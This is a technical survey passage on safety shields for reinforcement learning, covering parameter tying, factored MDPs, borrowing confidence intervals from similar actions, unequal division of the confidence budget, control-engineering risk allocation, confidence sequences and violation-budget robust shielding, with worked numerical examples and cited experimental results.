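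### When the graph must be learned

All these savings except the product rule depend on the graph. Without it, engineers can still learn which transitions exist if they know a minimum p_min for every transition probability. Kueffner and colleagues suggest spending part of the confidence budget, such as half, on this step. The algorithm computes a lower bound on the probability of each successor it has seen, and rules out undiscovered successors for a pair once these bounds add up to at least 1 − p_min. Meggendorfer and colleagues had required only a sum above p_min, which is far too weak. With a p_min of 0.01, a pair would pass once the lower bound for one successor exceeded 1%.

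Deterministic state-action pairs need no data if the transition graph is known, but they do if it is unknown. In the reference case, with half the budget and a p_min of 0.01, an action then needs about 1,350 tries that all lead to the same successor before the algorithm can treat its outcome as certain.

If the algorithm knows only the number of successors, as in the easier setting of Ashok and colleagues, it can stop looking for more once it has seen that many, without spending any budget. Until then, it can't safely determine a state's value from the graph, because one missing transition can change that value from 0 to 1.

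## Tied and factored models that share data between state-action pairs

If the graph is known, some state-action pairs may need no samples. We may also know from the physics that many pairs depend on the same unknown number, so a sample from any of them improves the estimate for all of them.

Suppose a robot moves on an icy grid of 20 by 20 cells with four moves in each cell, which makes 1,600 state-action pairs. Every move either succeeds or slips into a cell that the map shows, and the chance of slipping is the same everywhere. The dataset has 25 samples of each pair, and δ is 0.05. A designer who treats the pairs as unrelated divides the budget among 1,600 intervals, and Hoeffding's inequality gives each a half-width of

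√( ln(2 × 1,600 / 0.05) / (2 × 25) ) ≈ 0.47

A designer who estimates a single slip probability from all 40,000 samples gets

√( ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 40,000) ) ≈ 0.007

The shared interval is about 69 times narrower. Having 1,600 times as many samples accounts for a factor of 40, the square root of 1,600. Having one interval instead of 1,600 accounts for the remaining factor of 1.7. Each pair would need 120,000 samples to reach the same half-width separately, or 192 million across all pairs.

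If the robot slips 10% of the time and the only danger is slipping beside a hole, the worst-case risk of a move there falls from 0.57 to 0.107, so a shield with a 15% threshold then allows the move.

Sharing also helps with actions that the shield has blocked for lack of data, because harmless moves in the middle of the grid provide evidence about the moves beside the hole. If the engineers fix the total number of steps in advance, they also no longer need the correction for a random sample size n, because every step is a trial of the same slip probability.

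### Tying equal probabilities

A parametric MDP has formulas in place of transition probabilities. In the ice example, the formulas are p for a slip and 1 − p for a success, where p is an unknown parameter. Parameter tying pools the samples of all transitions with the same formula and divides the confidence budget among the distinct formulas. A formula that is just a number, such as 1/2, needs no share of the budget.

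*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) adds tying to SPIBB, which copies the old policy for any pair with fewer than a minimum number of samples. For each pair, the tied version counts the samples from all pairs whose outcomes have the same set of formulas. The whole set must match because SPIBB plans with a single estimate of each probability, and estimates pooled one formula at a time may not add up to 1. Intervals avoid this problem, so a shield can pool by individual formula.

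The experiments used a minimum of 200 samples and repeated each test with 1,024 random seeds. In a 5 by 5 gridworld, every move goes in the intended direction with the same probability p and in each of the other three directions with probability (1 − p)/3. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors with 1,321 states, the opponent's choice depends only on the agent's previous move, so three distributions describe it. Tying reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100 in both environments. This is plausible for the gridworld, where collecting 200 samples for each of the 100 state-action pairs would take at least 20,000 steps, but a few hundred steps can be enough when the pairs share a count. Tying changed nothing in Pac-Man, which has no shared parameters in this benchmark.

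In the worst runs on three benchmarks, the new policy did worse than the old one, and the drop was larger with tying. Engelen and colleagues explain that with tying, one bad estimate affects many state-action pairs. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the minimum to 1,000 samples suppressed the effect and kept most of the gain.

They add that every drop stayed within the loss that the theory allows, but this is weak reassurance because the allowed loss is so large. In rock-paper-scissors with 200 samples, it is about 41 points, while the total score over 20 rounds can only range from −20 to 20. Even with 1,000 samples, it is about 19.

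The same concentration of errors would occur in a shield. With tying, the probability that some interval is wrong is still at most δ, but on the icy grid a wrong shared interval affects all 1,600 moves instead of one.

### Probabilities that are related but unequal

Tying does not share data between two formulas that contain the same parameters but differ. Suppose some cells of the grid are bare ice, some are gravel, and some are half covered, with a slip probability halfway between the other two. Tying gives separate intervals of 0.10 to 0.40 for ice (which has few samples), 0 to 0.06 for gravel, and 0.14 to 0.16 for the half-covered cells.

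Together, these intervals bound the slip probability on ice more tightly than the ice samples do alone. That probability is twice the half-covered value minus the gravel value, so it lies between 2 × 0.14 − 0.06 = 0.22 and 2 × 0.16 − 0 = 0.32. This deduction uses none of the confidence budget, because it is correct whenever the three original intervals are. If the only danger is a slip into a hole, a shield with a 35% threshold can now allow the move on ice.

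Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, turn this into a general method. They first tie transitions whose probabilities have the same formula. Each resulting interval for a formula f then gives a condition on the parameters, l ≤ f ≤ u. The parameter values that meet all the conditions form a region, which contains the true values with probability at least 1 − δ. The region can narrow the interval even for a formula that never occurred in the data.

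It also limits the imaginary opponent in robust value iteration, who can no longer assume a strong wind in one cell and a weak one in the next. Unfortunately, finding the best policy against such an opponent is NP-hard in general, so the method uses one of three approximations. All of them enlarge the set of possible models, which keeps the guarantee valid:

- The opponent may choose a different point of the region for each state-action pair. This is the tightest approximation, but it requires solving a linear program for every pair in every sweep.
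- The algorithm computes the lowest and highest value of each formula over the region. This takes two linear programs per formula, done once, and produces an ordinary interval MDP.
- The algorithm computes only the lowest and highest value of each parameter. This takes less work, but it discards the connections between parameters. If the data show that two parameters average exactly 0.5 and say nothing else about them, each can still be anything from 0 to 1, and so can the average calculated from their separate ranges.

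When a formula multiplies parameters together, the conditions are no longer linear. Schnitzer and colleagues handle this with McCormick envelopes, four linear inequalities that bound the product of two numbers with known limits.

Their tests used 100,000 simulated runs with random actions and a δ of 0.001. For the policy that is optimal in the true model, they calculated the lowest and highest values consistent with the data. The table gives the difference between these values, divided by the true value, for the largest version of each benchmark.

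| Benchmark | Tying only | Range of each parameter | Range of each formula | Separate choice for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Betting game | 3.98 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Customer engagement | 0.15 | 15.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Mars rover | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.06 | over 2 hours |
| Underwater glider | 464 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | over 2 hours |
| Two betting games | 3.39 | 0.22 | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

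The rover result is the most relevant to shields because its value is a probability of success. The model has 9.6 million transitions but only 1,543 formulas and six parameters. With tying alone, the guaranteed success probability was 0. Also using the range of each formula raised it to 0.599 on the same data and increased the calculation time from 2,169 to 2,306 seconds. In a reach-avoid task, that lowers the worst-case risk from 1 to about 0.40.

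Cutting the number of intervals from 9.6 million to 1,543 narrows a Hoeffding interval by a factor of only about 1.26. Most of the improvement comes from using data from well-sampled positions for the others too. The range of each formula is the best default, but the model in the last row has 185,209 formulas, too many to process in two hours.

### One small distribution for each state variable

Many environments consist of parts that change separately. Suppose an administrator looks after ten computers connected in a ring. Each computer is either running or down, and its chance of failing depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. In each step the administrator can repair one computer or do nothing. Modelled as an ordinary MDP, the network has 1,024 states and 11 actions, which makes 11,264 state-action pairs, each with up to 1,024 successors.

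A factored MDP stores a small distribution for each variable, here each computer. The probability of a next state is the product of the probabilities for the individual computers. Each computer needs at most 16 distributions, one for each combination of three machine states and whether there is a repair. The whole model has at most 160 distributions with two outcomes each. If the computers were identical, tying their distributions would reduce the number to at most 16.

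*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) counts samples for each of these small distributions, so one step of the network gives ten observations, one per computer. If 100,000 steps are spread evenly over all states and actions, an ordinary state-action pair has about nine samples. A small distribution has about 11,000 if its computer is not being repaired and 1,100 if it is. In this example, the confidence budget is divided equally among the 320 outcomes of the small distributions, instead of among up to 11.5 million transitions.

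Finding the worst case is harder because the opponent now chooses one distribution per variable and the model multiplies them. Suppose computer A fails with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and computer B with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying the ends of the intervals gives an upper limit of 0.18 on the probability that both fail and 0.24 on the probability that only B fails. If a violation occurs whenever B fails, these limits add up to a risk of 0.42, although B fails with a probability of at most 0.3. The sum is too high because the first limit uses A's highest failure probability and the second uses its lowest.

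Schnitzer and colleagues prove that the true worst case combines extreme points of the separate sets, so an algorithm can find it by trying every combination. Because the number of combinations can grow exponentially, they also use McCormick envelopes, which give the correct 0.30 in the example. In tests on seven benchmarks with six interval widths each, the envelopes matched the exact answer every time, to the precision reported. On an aircraft model, the envelopes took 44 seconds and the exact method took 2,536. Multiplying interval ends took 6 seconds, but with the widest intervals it certified a 0.4% chance of success where the exact answer was 4%.

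In the learning experiments, an ordinary interval MDP first processed a million simulated runs. The next table shows how many runs the factored versions needed to certify the same result, with δ = 0.0001.

| Benchmark | L1 balls | Multiplied interval ends | McCormick envelopes | Saving with McCormick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 300,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 | 17 times |
| Stock trading | 550,000 | 150,000 | 70,000 | 14 times |
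| Frozen Lake, two agents | 120,000 | 36,000 | 16,000 | 63 times |
| Computer network | 750,000 | 45,000 | 13,000 | 77 times |
| Two drones | 9,600 | 21,000 | 1,300 | 770 times |

The drone figure is less impressive than it looks because the factored model was matching a very weak result. After a million runs, the ordinary model could guarantee only a 7% chance of a safe delivery. The aircraft comparison, at a guaranteed 50%, is closer to what a user would want.

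### Borrowing an interval from a similar pair

Sometimes two actions are similar but not equal, and no formula connects them. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) gives the example of a tightrope walker who practises on a rope near the ground before crossing between two buildings. The designer provides a function that matches the outcomes of one action to those of another, such as a step forward on each rope. The designer also provides Δ, an upper limit on the L1 distance between the matched distributions.

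If the L1 ball for a well-sampled action has radius ε, and another action's distribution is within L1 distance Δ of that action's, then the other distribution lies within ε + Δ of the ball's centre. Suppose a pair in the icy grid has 25 samples, and a similar pair at distance 0.05 has 10,000. With two outcomes, the interval's half-width is half the L1 radius, so the interval borrowed from the similar pair has a half-width of 0.024 + 0.025, or about 0.049, compared with 0.47 from the pair's own data. The pair's own data give a narrower interval after about 2,350 samples.

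Borrowing works when the agent can practise one safe action many times. More practice doesn't remove Δ, though, so in this example the half-width can never fall below 0.025. Unlike pooling, borrowing uses only the best single source, so if all 1,600 pairs in the grid have 25 samples and are at distance zero from each other, every half-width stays at 0.47.

Roderick and colleagues use these borrowed intervals to enlarge a set of safe actions while the agent learns. The agent starts with a small set that the designer knows to be safe. When its preferred route includes an action outside the set, it takes similar actions inside the set until it has learned every state that the new action can lead to. The algorithm adds the action if each of those states has a safe action and there is a safe way back.

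To rule out unseen outcomes, the algorithm needs a known minimum transition probability, as in learning a graph. If this minimum is 0.1 and the borrowed radius is below 0.05, an outcome that never occurred must be impossible. In the theory, half of that radius covers the distance. In a world of 400 states, reducing the other half to 0.025 would take about 920,000 samples of the practice action, even with the same share of the budget as in the icy grid. If the action has only two possible successors and both are known, the number falls to about 35,000.

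A shield with a known graph can skip this step, but it can still use the intervals from shared data to estimate risks between 0 and 1, which the safe set doesn't measure.

The experiments used a grid with five islands surrounded by dangerous states and a platform game in which a bad jump leads to a fall. In five trials, the agents restricted to the safe set never reached a dangerous state. On the islands, three unrestricted learners reached 85, 915 and 5,016 dangerous states on average. Agents that chose what to practise according to the preferred route also took far fewer poor actions than agents that expanded the safe set in every direction.

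### When the assumed sharing is false

The confidence budget limits the probability of an unlucky sample, but it does not protect against a wrong formula. Suppose 40 of the 1,600 pairs on the icy grid lie on wet ice, where the robot slips 40% of the time, and the others have a slip probability of 10%. The pooled rate is 10.75%, with an interval from about 10.1% to 11.4%. A shield with a 15% threshold therefore allows a move on wet ice beside a hole, even though the robot slips there 40% of the time. More data doesn't correct this, because the interval narrows around the wrong rate.

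A designer can check for such errors by also calculating a separate interval for each pair, with a second budget of 0.05. With Clopper-Pearson intervals, a pair contradicts the pooled interval if it has 12 or more slips in 25 tries. On average, about 11 of the 40 wet pairs would have that many, so the check would almost certainly raise an alarm. But if the wet ice had a slip probability of 20%, the check would raise an alarm in only about 6% of datasets, and the shield would still allow moves with twice the estimated risk. Detecting small differences takes many samples per pair, which pooling was meant to avoid.

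The region method of Schnitzer and colleagues includes a partial check. If no parameter values meet all the conditions, this points to a mistake, because it happens with probability at most δ when the formulas are correct. The check can't detect the wet ice, however, because tying has already merged all the samples into one interval for p, and some value of p always fits a single interval. When the region is empty, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest returning to the intervals from before the projection. Those intervals are also tied, so if the mistake is in the tying, a safe fallback has to use separate intervals for each state-action pair.

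A factored model can be wrong even when each factor's distribution is correct. If gusts blow each of two drones off course 10% of the time, a model that treats the drones as independent gives a 1% chance that both drift together. If the same gusts hit both, the chance is 10%. A designer who thinks to check can find this error quickly by comparing the model's 1% with how often both drones drift together in the data.

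The learning experiments of Engelen and colleagues and both sets of experiments by Schnitzer and colleagues give the algorithm the correct structure. The main experiments of Roderick and colleagues compare ways of exploring and don't test misleading analogies. The measured savings therefore show what sharing can achieve when the designer's assumptions are right, but not how badly a shield would fail when they are wrong.

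A designer who is only fairly sure that the slip probabilities are equal can still pool the data and add a margin, like the distance in an analogy. Suppose the slip probabilities on the grid differ from one another by at most 0.02. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for the average when each try has its own probability, and no pair's probability is more than 0.02 from that average. Widening the pooled interval by 0.02 on each side gives a half-width of 0.027, which is four times the half-width under exact sharing but about 17 times smaller than the half-width from separate estimates.

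## A bottleneck action that gets a larger share of the budget

Pooling helps when an action resembles others, but some important actions are unique. Suppose a robot works on one bank of a river, all the rewards are on the other bank, and a single bridge connects the two. Each crossing ends either on the far bank, where the robot is safe, or in the water. With a threshold θ of 1% and the reference share of 0.000005, a shield with Clopper-Pearson intervals allows the crossing after 1,284 crossings without an accident. If the dataset has only 500 crossings, all successful, the worst-case risk is about 2.5%, so the shield blocks the bridge and the robot earns no reward.

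The shares don't have to be equal, so the designer can give the bridge more than each of the other 9,999 transitions. If the bridge gets half of the budget, a share of 0.025, its worst-case risk after the same 500 crossings is 0.9%, and the shield allows it. The table shows how many failure-free tries the bridge needs for different parts of the budget, and how many any other action of the same kind then needs.

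| Part of the budget for the bridge | Tries, bridge | Tries, any other action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (equal shares) | 1,284 | 1,284 |
| 1% | 826 | 1,285 |
| 10% | 597 | 1,294 |
| 50% | 437 | 1,353 |
| 90% | 378 | 1,513 |

Giving the bridge half the budget cuts the number of tries it requires by about two thirds and raises the number for each other action by about 5%. Most of that reduction comes from the first tenth of the budget, which adds only ten tries for each other action. Even with the entire budget, the bridge would require 368 tries, so no division helps if there are fewer crossings than that.

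The saving shrinks as the number of important transitions grows. Each bridge needs 895 tries if 100 bridges share half the budget, and 1,124 if 1,000 share it.

### The price of allowing an action

The calculation also works in reverse. An action with n failure-free tries passes the threshold if its share is at least

2 × (1 − θ)ⁿ

At θ = 1%, allowing an action takes 26% of the reference budget after 500 failure-free tries, 0.17% after 1,000, and about 0.001% after 1,500. Every 229 further failure-free tries cut this share by a factor of ten. With about a tenth of the budget, a shield could therefore allow 9,000 actions that each have 1,500 failure-free tries, leaving the rest for a few rarely tried ones.

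For a threshold shield, dividing the budget then means choosing the most valuable set of actions whose required shares add up to no more than δ. Engineers can calculate these shares in advance only if they have fixed the number of tries, and the shares are sufficient only if no failures occur. With one accident in the 500 crossings, half the budget would again be too small a share for the shield to allow the bridge.

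### The best division for a weighted sum of half-widths

A more general approach gives each interval a weight w, which states how much a unit of its half-width costs the user, and minimises the total cost. With Hoeffding's inequality, the total is

sum over all intervals of wᵢ × √( ln(2/δᵢ) / (2nᵢ) )

where interval i has nᵢ samples and a share of δᵢ, and the shares must add up to δ. Adding a tiny amount ε to one share lowers the total by

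ε × wᵢ / ( δᵢ × √( 8nᵢ ln(2/δᵢ) ) )

If this gain were larger for one interval than for another, moving some budget to the first would lower the total. At the best division, the gain is therefore the same for every interval, which means that

δᵢ = C × wᵢ / √( nᵢ ln(2/δᵢ) )

with the constant C chosen so that the shares add up to δ. The share appears on both sides, but the logarithm changes so slowly that a few rounds of substitution are enough: start with equal shares, compute the right-hand side, rescale it to add up to δ, and repeat. The total is a convex function of the shares, so the result is the true minimum.

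The rule is simpler for Clopper-Pearson intervals with no observed failures. Their upper end is about ln(2/δᵢ)/nᵢ, so by the same argument each share is proportional to wᵢ/nᵢ. If all transitions have equally many samples and the bridge matters as much as all the others together, the bridge gets half the budget, compared with about 65% under the Hoeffding rule.

The rule gains little when the weights are similar. Suppose half of the 10,000 transitions have 100 samples each, the other half have 10,000 each, and all the weights are equal. The rule gives each poorly sampled transition about eleven times the share of each well-sampled one. The intervals for the poorly sampled transitions narrow by 2.4%, the others widen by 6.7%, and the total width falls by less than 2%. Unequal shares are worth using only when a few intervals matter hundreds or thousands of times more than the rest.

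### Where the weights could come from

A designer can find some bottlenecks from the known graph, without any data. The designer removes one state-action pair at a time and checks whether the goal is still reachable from the start. If it isn't, every successful run must use that pair. The check misses near-bottlenecks, such as a bridge whose only alternative is a detour of 500 steps.

An earlier dataset, perhaps from a previous version of the robot, can show which actions good policies use and which of those have few samples. It doesn't have to describe the current environment accurately. Poor weights make the wrong intervals narrow, but the guarantee still holds because the shares still add up to δ. If the designer gives half the budget to a useless bridge, the only effect is that the other actions need about 5% more tries.

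The third source is the sensitivity of the answer to each interval. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate it. A Markov chain is an MDP with a fixed policy, and the robust version has uncertain probabilities. In the paper's example, a vehicle delivers a package across five types of terrain, each with an unknown probability of slipping. One terrain type has 12 samples and another has 60. The estimated travel time is most sensitive to the slip probability on the terrain with 60 samples. But when the calculation includes the width of the intervals, one more sample there lowers the upper bound on the travel time by only 0.07 steps, compared with 2.74 steps for the terrain with 12. A third terrain type has a sensitivity of zero because the vehicle's route never crosses it.

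The method computes these derivatives by differentiating a linear program. It can identify the few parameters with the largest derivatives without calculating the others, and it handles models with over a million states and thousands of parameters. Badings and colleagues differentiate with respect to sample sizes, but the same approach could use the shares as parameters, since a share affects the model only through the ends of its interval.

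The zero sensitivity for the unvisited terrain would be misleading for a shield, because a shield has to assess every action the agent might try. A designer would have to combine the sensitivities for several starting states and policies, or accept a shield that is more cautious away from the expected route.

### Moving samples instead of budget

When engineers can choose what to sample, extra samples usually help far more than a larger share of the budget. The share affects the half-width only through the logarithm, which is about 12.9 in the reference case. In that case, 1% more samples narrows an interval as much as a 14% larger share, and doubling the samples narrows it as much as multiplying the share by about 630.

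Dividing a fixed number of samples to minimise the weighted sum of Hoeffding half-widths shows the same difference. Each sample size is then proportional to w to the power 2/3, so a transition with 1,000 times the weight of another gets 100 times as many samples and an interval ten times narrower. If it instead got 1,000 times the reference share of the confidence budget, its interval would be only about 1.5 times narrower. Badings and colleagues use their derivatives to decide where to sample next.

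Moving budget is still better than collecting more samples when samples are unavailable, as with a fixed dataset, or expensive or dangerous to collect. If the true accident rate on the bridge is 0.1%, the 847 extra crossings needed under an equal split would destroy nearly one robot on average. Moving budget requires no new data and almost no computation.

### Shares chosen after seeing the data

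Looking at the data to find promising actions that narrowly miss the threshold, then giving them more budget, invalidates the guarantee. The union bound assumes that each interval has a fixed share and misses the true value with at most that probability. An action that gets a large share only when its data look good gets it in the datasets where chance is most likely to have hidden the danger.

Suppose there are 100 bridges, each with 437 recorded crossings and a true accident rate of 1.2%, so the shield should block them all. The designer looks at the data first, then gives half the budget to a bridge with no recorded accidents. Each bridge has a 0.5% chance of having no recorded accidents, but there is a 40% chance that at least one of the 100 has none. Whenever that happens, the shield allows an unsafe bridge, although the stated budget is 5%. If the designer had chosen the bridge before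 seeing the data, the risk would have been 0.5%.

Sample sizes can leak the same information. If each run continues until the robot ends up in the water, the bridges where it happened to fall in less often have more crossings, so a rule that favours bridges with many crossings also favours those with lucky samples.

The safest remedy is to set the shares from the graph, or from older data, before looking at the data that the intervals use. The designer can also split the data, using some complete runs as a pilot to choose the shares and the rest to calculate the intervals. With 5% of the data in the pilot, the bridge needs 460 tries in total and the other actions 1,425. With 20%, the other actions need 1,692, nearly a third more than under equal shares, so a small pilot is better. In future work, Kueffner and colleagues plan to set the distribution of confidence with a similar method, which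 they call pre-sampling.

A designer can also safely choose a plan after seeing the data by taking a further union bound over the options, provided that they are few and fixed in advance. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) uses this argument for parameters that a learner picks from a finite set. Suppose the designer wants to see the data before giving half the budget to either bridge A or bridge B. Each plan then has to work with a total budget of δ/2, so the chosen bridge gets δ/4 and needs 505 tries, and the other actions need 1,422.

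Averaging the two plans' shares beforehand is better still. Bridges A and B each get a quarter of δ and need 505 tries, the other actions need only 1,353 each, and the designer doesn't have to choose between the plans. Averaging always does at least as well as the extra union bound, because an interval's average share over several plans is at least its share in any one plan divided by the number of plans. The extra union bound is still useful when the plans differ in more than their shares, such as in how they group successors.

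### Risk allocation in control engineering

Control engineers have used unequal shares since at least 2008 for a related problem, in which a planner has to keep the total probability of hitting any obstacle during a mission below a limit. The union bound lets the planner divide that limit among the time steps and obstacles. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) illustrates unequal shares with a racing driver who accepts some total risk of hitting a wall. The driver should keep a narrow margin at the corners, where cutting close saves time, and a wide one on the straights, where it doesn't.

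Their algorithm, iterative risk allocation, starts with equal shares and plans the best path. Where the path does not touch its safety margin, the algorithm lowers the share towards the path's actual risk there. It divides the freed budget equally among the places where the path touches the margin, then plans again. No round makes the plan worse, but the algorithm may not reach the best allocation.

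In *Iterative Risk Allocation*, Ono and Williams tested the algorithm on 237 random problems with a 5% limit on the probability of failure. Its plans had an average cost of 0.091, compared with 0.350 for an older method based on a cruder bound. The older method's plans cost more because they left nearly all of the permitted risk unused. Their true failure probability was less than 0.001%, compared with 3.8% for the new algorithm. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compared iterative allocation with a fixed equal split, which the earlier test did not include. With a limit of 3%, the equal split stayed far below the permitted risk, whereas iterative allocation came very close to it.

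Later work refined the idea. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) assigns no risk to constraints that hold for every value of the random variables, much as a shield can skip pairs that the graph settles. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) allocates the risk while the controller runs.

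A shield can't copy the iterative algorithm directly. Ono and Williams assume that the disturbances follow a normal distribution with a known variance, so their planner can examine its own path and reallocate any number of times without affecting the guarantee. A shield's shares cover errors in the data, so reallocating them after seeing which actions fail repeats the mistake in the 100 bridges example.

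### Shares that differ across steps, states and time

Statistical model checking has used unequal shares mainly to divide the budget over time. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2020) bounds the probability of reaching a target within h steps, for each h in turn, and gives each h its own share. (PCTL is a formal language for stating such probabilities.) The paper suggests equal shares when the number of steps is fixed. When it is unlimited, step h gets (1 − λ)λʰ⁻¹ of the budget for some λ between 0 and 1.

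They don't compare the two, but the difference is easy to calculate for a model with 1,000 state-action pairs and δ = 0.05. Compared with an equal split over ten steps, a λ of 0.5 makes the Hoeffding interval for step 1 about 6% narrower and the one for step 10 about 17% wider. A λ of 0.9 leaves the interval for step 1 unchanged and makes the one for step 50 only 18% wider. A more serious problem is that the algorithm checks its intervals after every iteration without dividing the budget among the checks. All its test runs still gave correct answers, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the looseness of Hoeffding's bound.

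*Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) deals with infinitely many states, where an equal split would leave every share at zero. It gives smaller shares to states described by larger numbers. The shares are fixed in advance, so the union bound remains valid, but they are chosen to make a proof work rather than to favour important actions.

Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for some transition probabilities, an algorithm that keeps checking standard intervals forever, using the whole budget each time, is certain to get an interval that misses the true value at some point. A valid alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the promised probability, all contain the true value, however long the series becomes.

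One way to build such a sequence is to give each check its own share of the confidence budget. The shares have to shrink, but not too fast. If an algorithm checks every 100 samples and halves the share each time, the logarithm in the Hoeffding bound grows in proportion to the sample size, so the half-width never falls below about 0.059. With shares proportional to 1/i² for check i, the half-width shrinks to zero. More elaborate sequences take advantage of the overlap between the samples behind neighbouring estimates, so their intervals are only slightly wider than those for a single check.

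The order of division also matters. Earlier algorithms, such as Ashok and colleagues', divided the budget among rounds first. Kueffner and colleagues divide it among the state-action pairs first and then over time, which they count separately for each pair. Suppose the agent has visited some pair only 30 times by the tenth round. Dividing by rounds first, with the share halving each round, shrinks the pair's share by a factor of 1,024. Dividing by pairs first, with the share halving roughly each time the pair's own sample size doubles, shrinks it by a factor of 16.

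The experiments covered 20 methods on 16 benchmark models. The score in the table is the average number of samples a method needed, relative to the best method for each model.

| Interval and spending of the budget over time | Rounds first | Pairs first |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, 1/i² shares | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| Clopper-Pearson, halving shares | 19 | 1.6 |
| Hoeffding, 1/i² shares | 6.8 | 3.3 |
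| Hoeffding, halving shares | 22 | 2.7 |

The order of division doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the pairs-first algorithms also update their estimates after every sample and use them to choose where to go next. The best method overall scored 1.3, compared with 50 for the corrected version of the algorithm by Ashok and colleagues. The best method tests a pair's whole distribution at once, so it doesn't have to divide the pair's share of the budget among its successors.

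However, Kueffner and colleagues still divide the budget equally across state-action pairs. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) also gives every state the same share in its confidence bound. Meggendorfer and colleagues suggest, as future work, using stochastic gradient descent to find the states where extra budget would most improve the final answer. If the gradients came from the same data as the intervals, the shares would need one of the protections described above. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare equal with unequal shares across the state-action pairs of a learned model, so the gain from unequal shares in a real shield is still unknown.

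## A robust shield tested from 10 to 20,000 samples per pair

The threshold shields in the earlier sections compare each action's worst-case risk with a fixed number, so an agent can take the same risk again at every step. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead limit the probability that a whole run violates the specification. The user sets this limit, p, and the shield starts each run with a violation budget of p and tracks how much is left. The confidence budget is separate and still covers errors in the intervals.

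### How the violation budget works

At each step, the agent picks an action and also a budget v(s′) for every possible next state s′. If y is the current budget, the shield accepts the choice when two conditions hold:

- v(s′) is at least the worst-case risk of s′, for every next state
- the worst-case average of v(s′), over all distributions that fit inside the intervals, is at most y

The budget of the state the agent reaches becomes the new y. The agent may also pick an action at random, in which case the second condition applies to the average over its choices.

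For example, suppose a drone has a risk limit of 10% and considers an action that crashes 8% of the time and otherwise leads to a spot where it can stay safe. A crash has a risk of 1, so it needs a budget of 1. The safe spot's budget v must then satisfy 0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × v ≤ 0.10, so it can be at most 0.022. From there the drone may take a second 8% risk with a probability of at most 27%. With a 10% threshold, it could always take the second risk.

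The budget also allows some risks that a threshold would block. Suppose a drone reaches a rooftop by chance in one run out of five, and landing there fails 30% of the time. A 10% threshold blocks the landing, although only 6% of runs would end in a failed landing. A violation-budget shield allows it if the agent has set aside a budget of 0.3 for the rooftop.

The shield is safe because the average budget never rises from one step to the next, even in the worst case, and a run that has violated the specification has a budget of 1. The probability of a violation is therefore at most the average budget, which is at most p.

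The shield also allows every policy that is safe under all the probabilities in the learned sets. An agent following such a policy can give each next state a budget equal to the policy's worst-case probability of a violation from there. These budgets are never below the worst-case risk, because that risk is calculated for the safest policy. Their worst-case average equals the policy's worst-case probability of a violation from the current state, so the policy meets both conditions at every step.

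Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) introduced this design for environments with known probabilities in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it with limits between 0.1% and 5% on environments including a Pac-Man game with over 100,000 safety-relevant states. The shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training and converged within 100,000 steps. Two standard methods that build the safety constraint into training seemed to learn the constraint but not how to earn reward. The shielded agents learned much more slowly than unshielded ones only in a bridge-crossing task, where the direct route runs through lava.

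### How this fits with the impossibility result

The violation budget gets around the impossibility proof by Heck and colleagues. Their example has two equally likely rooms, each with a fatal action, and a limit of 50%. In their framework, a shield receives only the run so far and the policy's current proposed choice, so when the agent is in room A, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in room B.

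The agent has to divide its violation budget between the rooms before chance picks one. It can give room A a budget of 1 and room B a budget of 0, or the reverse, and the average is 0.5 either way. A policy that is fatal in both rooms would need an average of 1, so the shield rejects it. The theorem still holds because this shield uses information that the shields in the theorem don't have.

Engineers can't attach the shield to a finished policy until someone works out the policy's budgets. A learning agent has a larger task, because it has to choose a budget for every next state as well as an action.

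Without declared budgets, a shield's decision in one room depends on an assumption about how the policy acts in the others. Heck and colleagues describe an optimistic shield, which assumes the policy acts as safely as possible elsewhere. It allows the fatal action in both rooms and so breaks the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the policy acts as unsafely as possible elsewhere and allows the fatal action in neither room. Between these are shields they call saturated, which are safe but can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. One saturated shield allows the fatal action only in room A, another only in room B, and others split the permission between the rooms.

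They also build shields that approach saturation by adding choices from logged runs one at a time, as long as the worst policy the shield allows stays within the limit. With known probabilities, the gain over a shield that allows only the safest actions depends heavily on the limit. For a reward-seeking agent in a slippery corridor with a pit, both shields allowed 2% of choices at a 5% limit. At a 20% limit, the shield built from logs allowed 97%, while the shield limited to the safest actions still allowed 2%.

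In a power management task, the unshielded agent broke the specification in 47.9% of runs. A rule that allowed any action within a fixed margin of the safest left that rate unchanged, even when the limit was 1%. The shield built from logs met the limit and allowed 79% of choices.

### Two kinds of lost reward

The guarantee that every safe policy passes assumes that the agent can choose its budgets freely. The experiments in *Robust Shielding* use a simpler rule, which sets each next state's budget to its worst-case risk plus a margin, capped at 1. The margin is the same for every next state and as large as the current budget allows.

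This rule is safe, but it rules out some safe policies. In the two-room example, it gives each room a budget of 0.5. The agent may then take the fatal action half the time in either room, but it can't always take it in one room and never in the other. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, though it may be the wrong one for the task.

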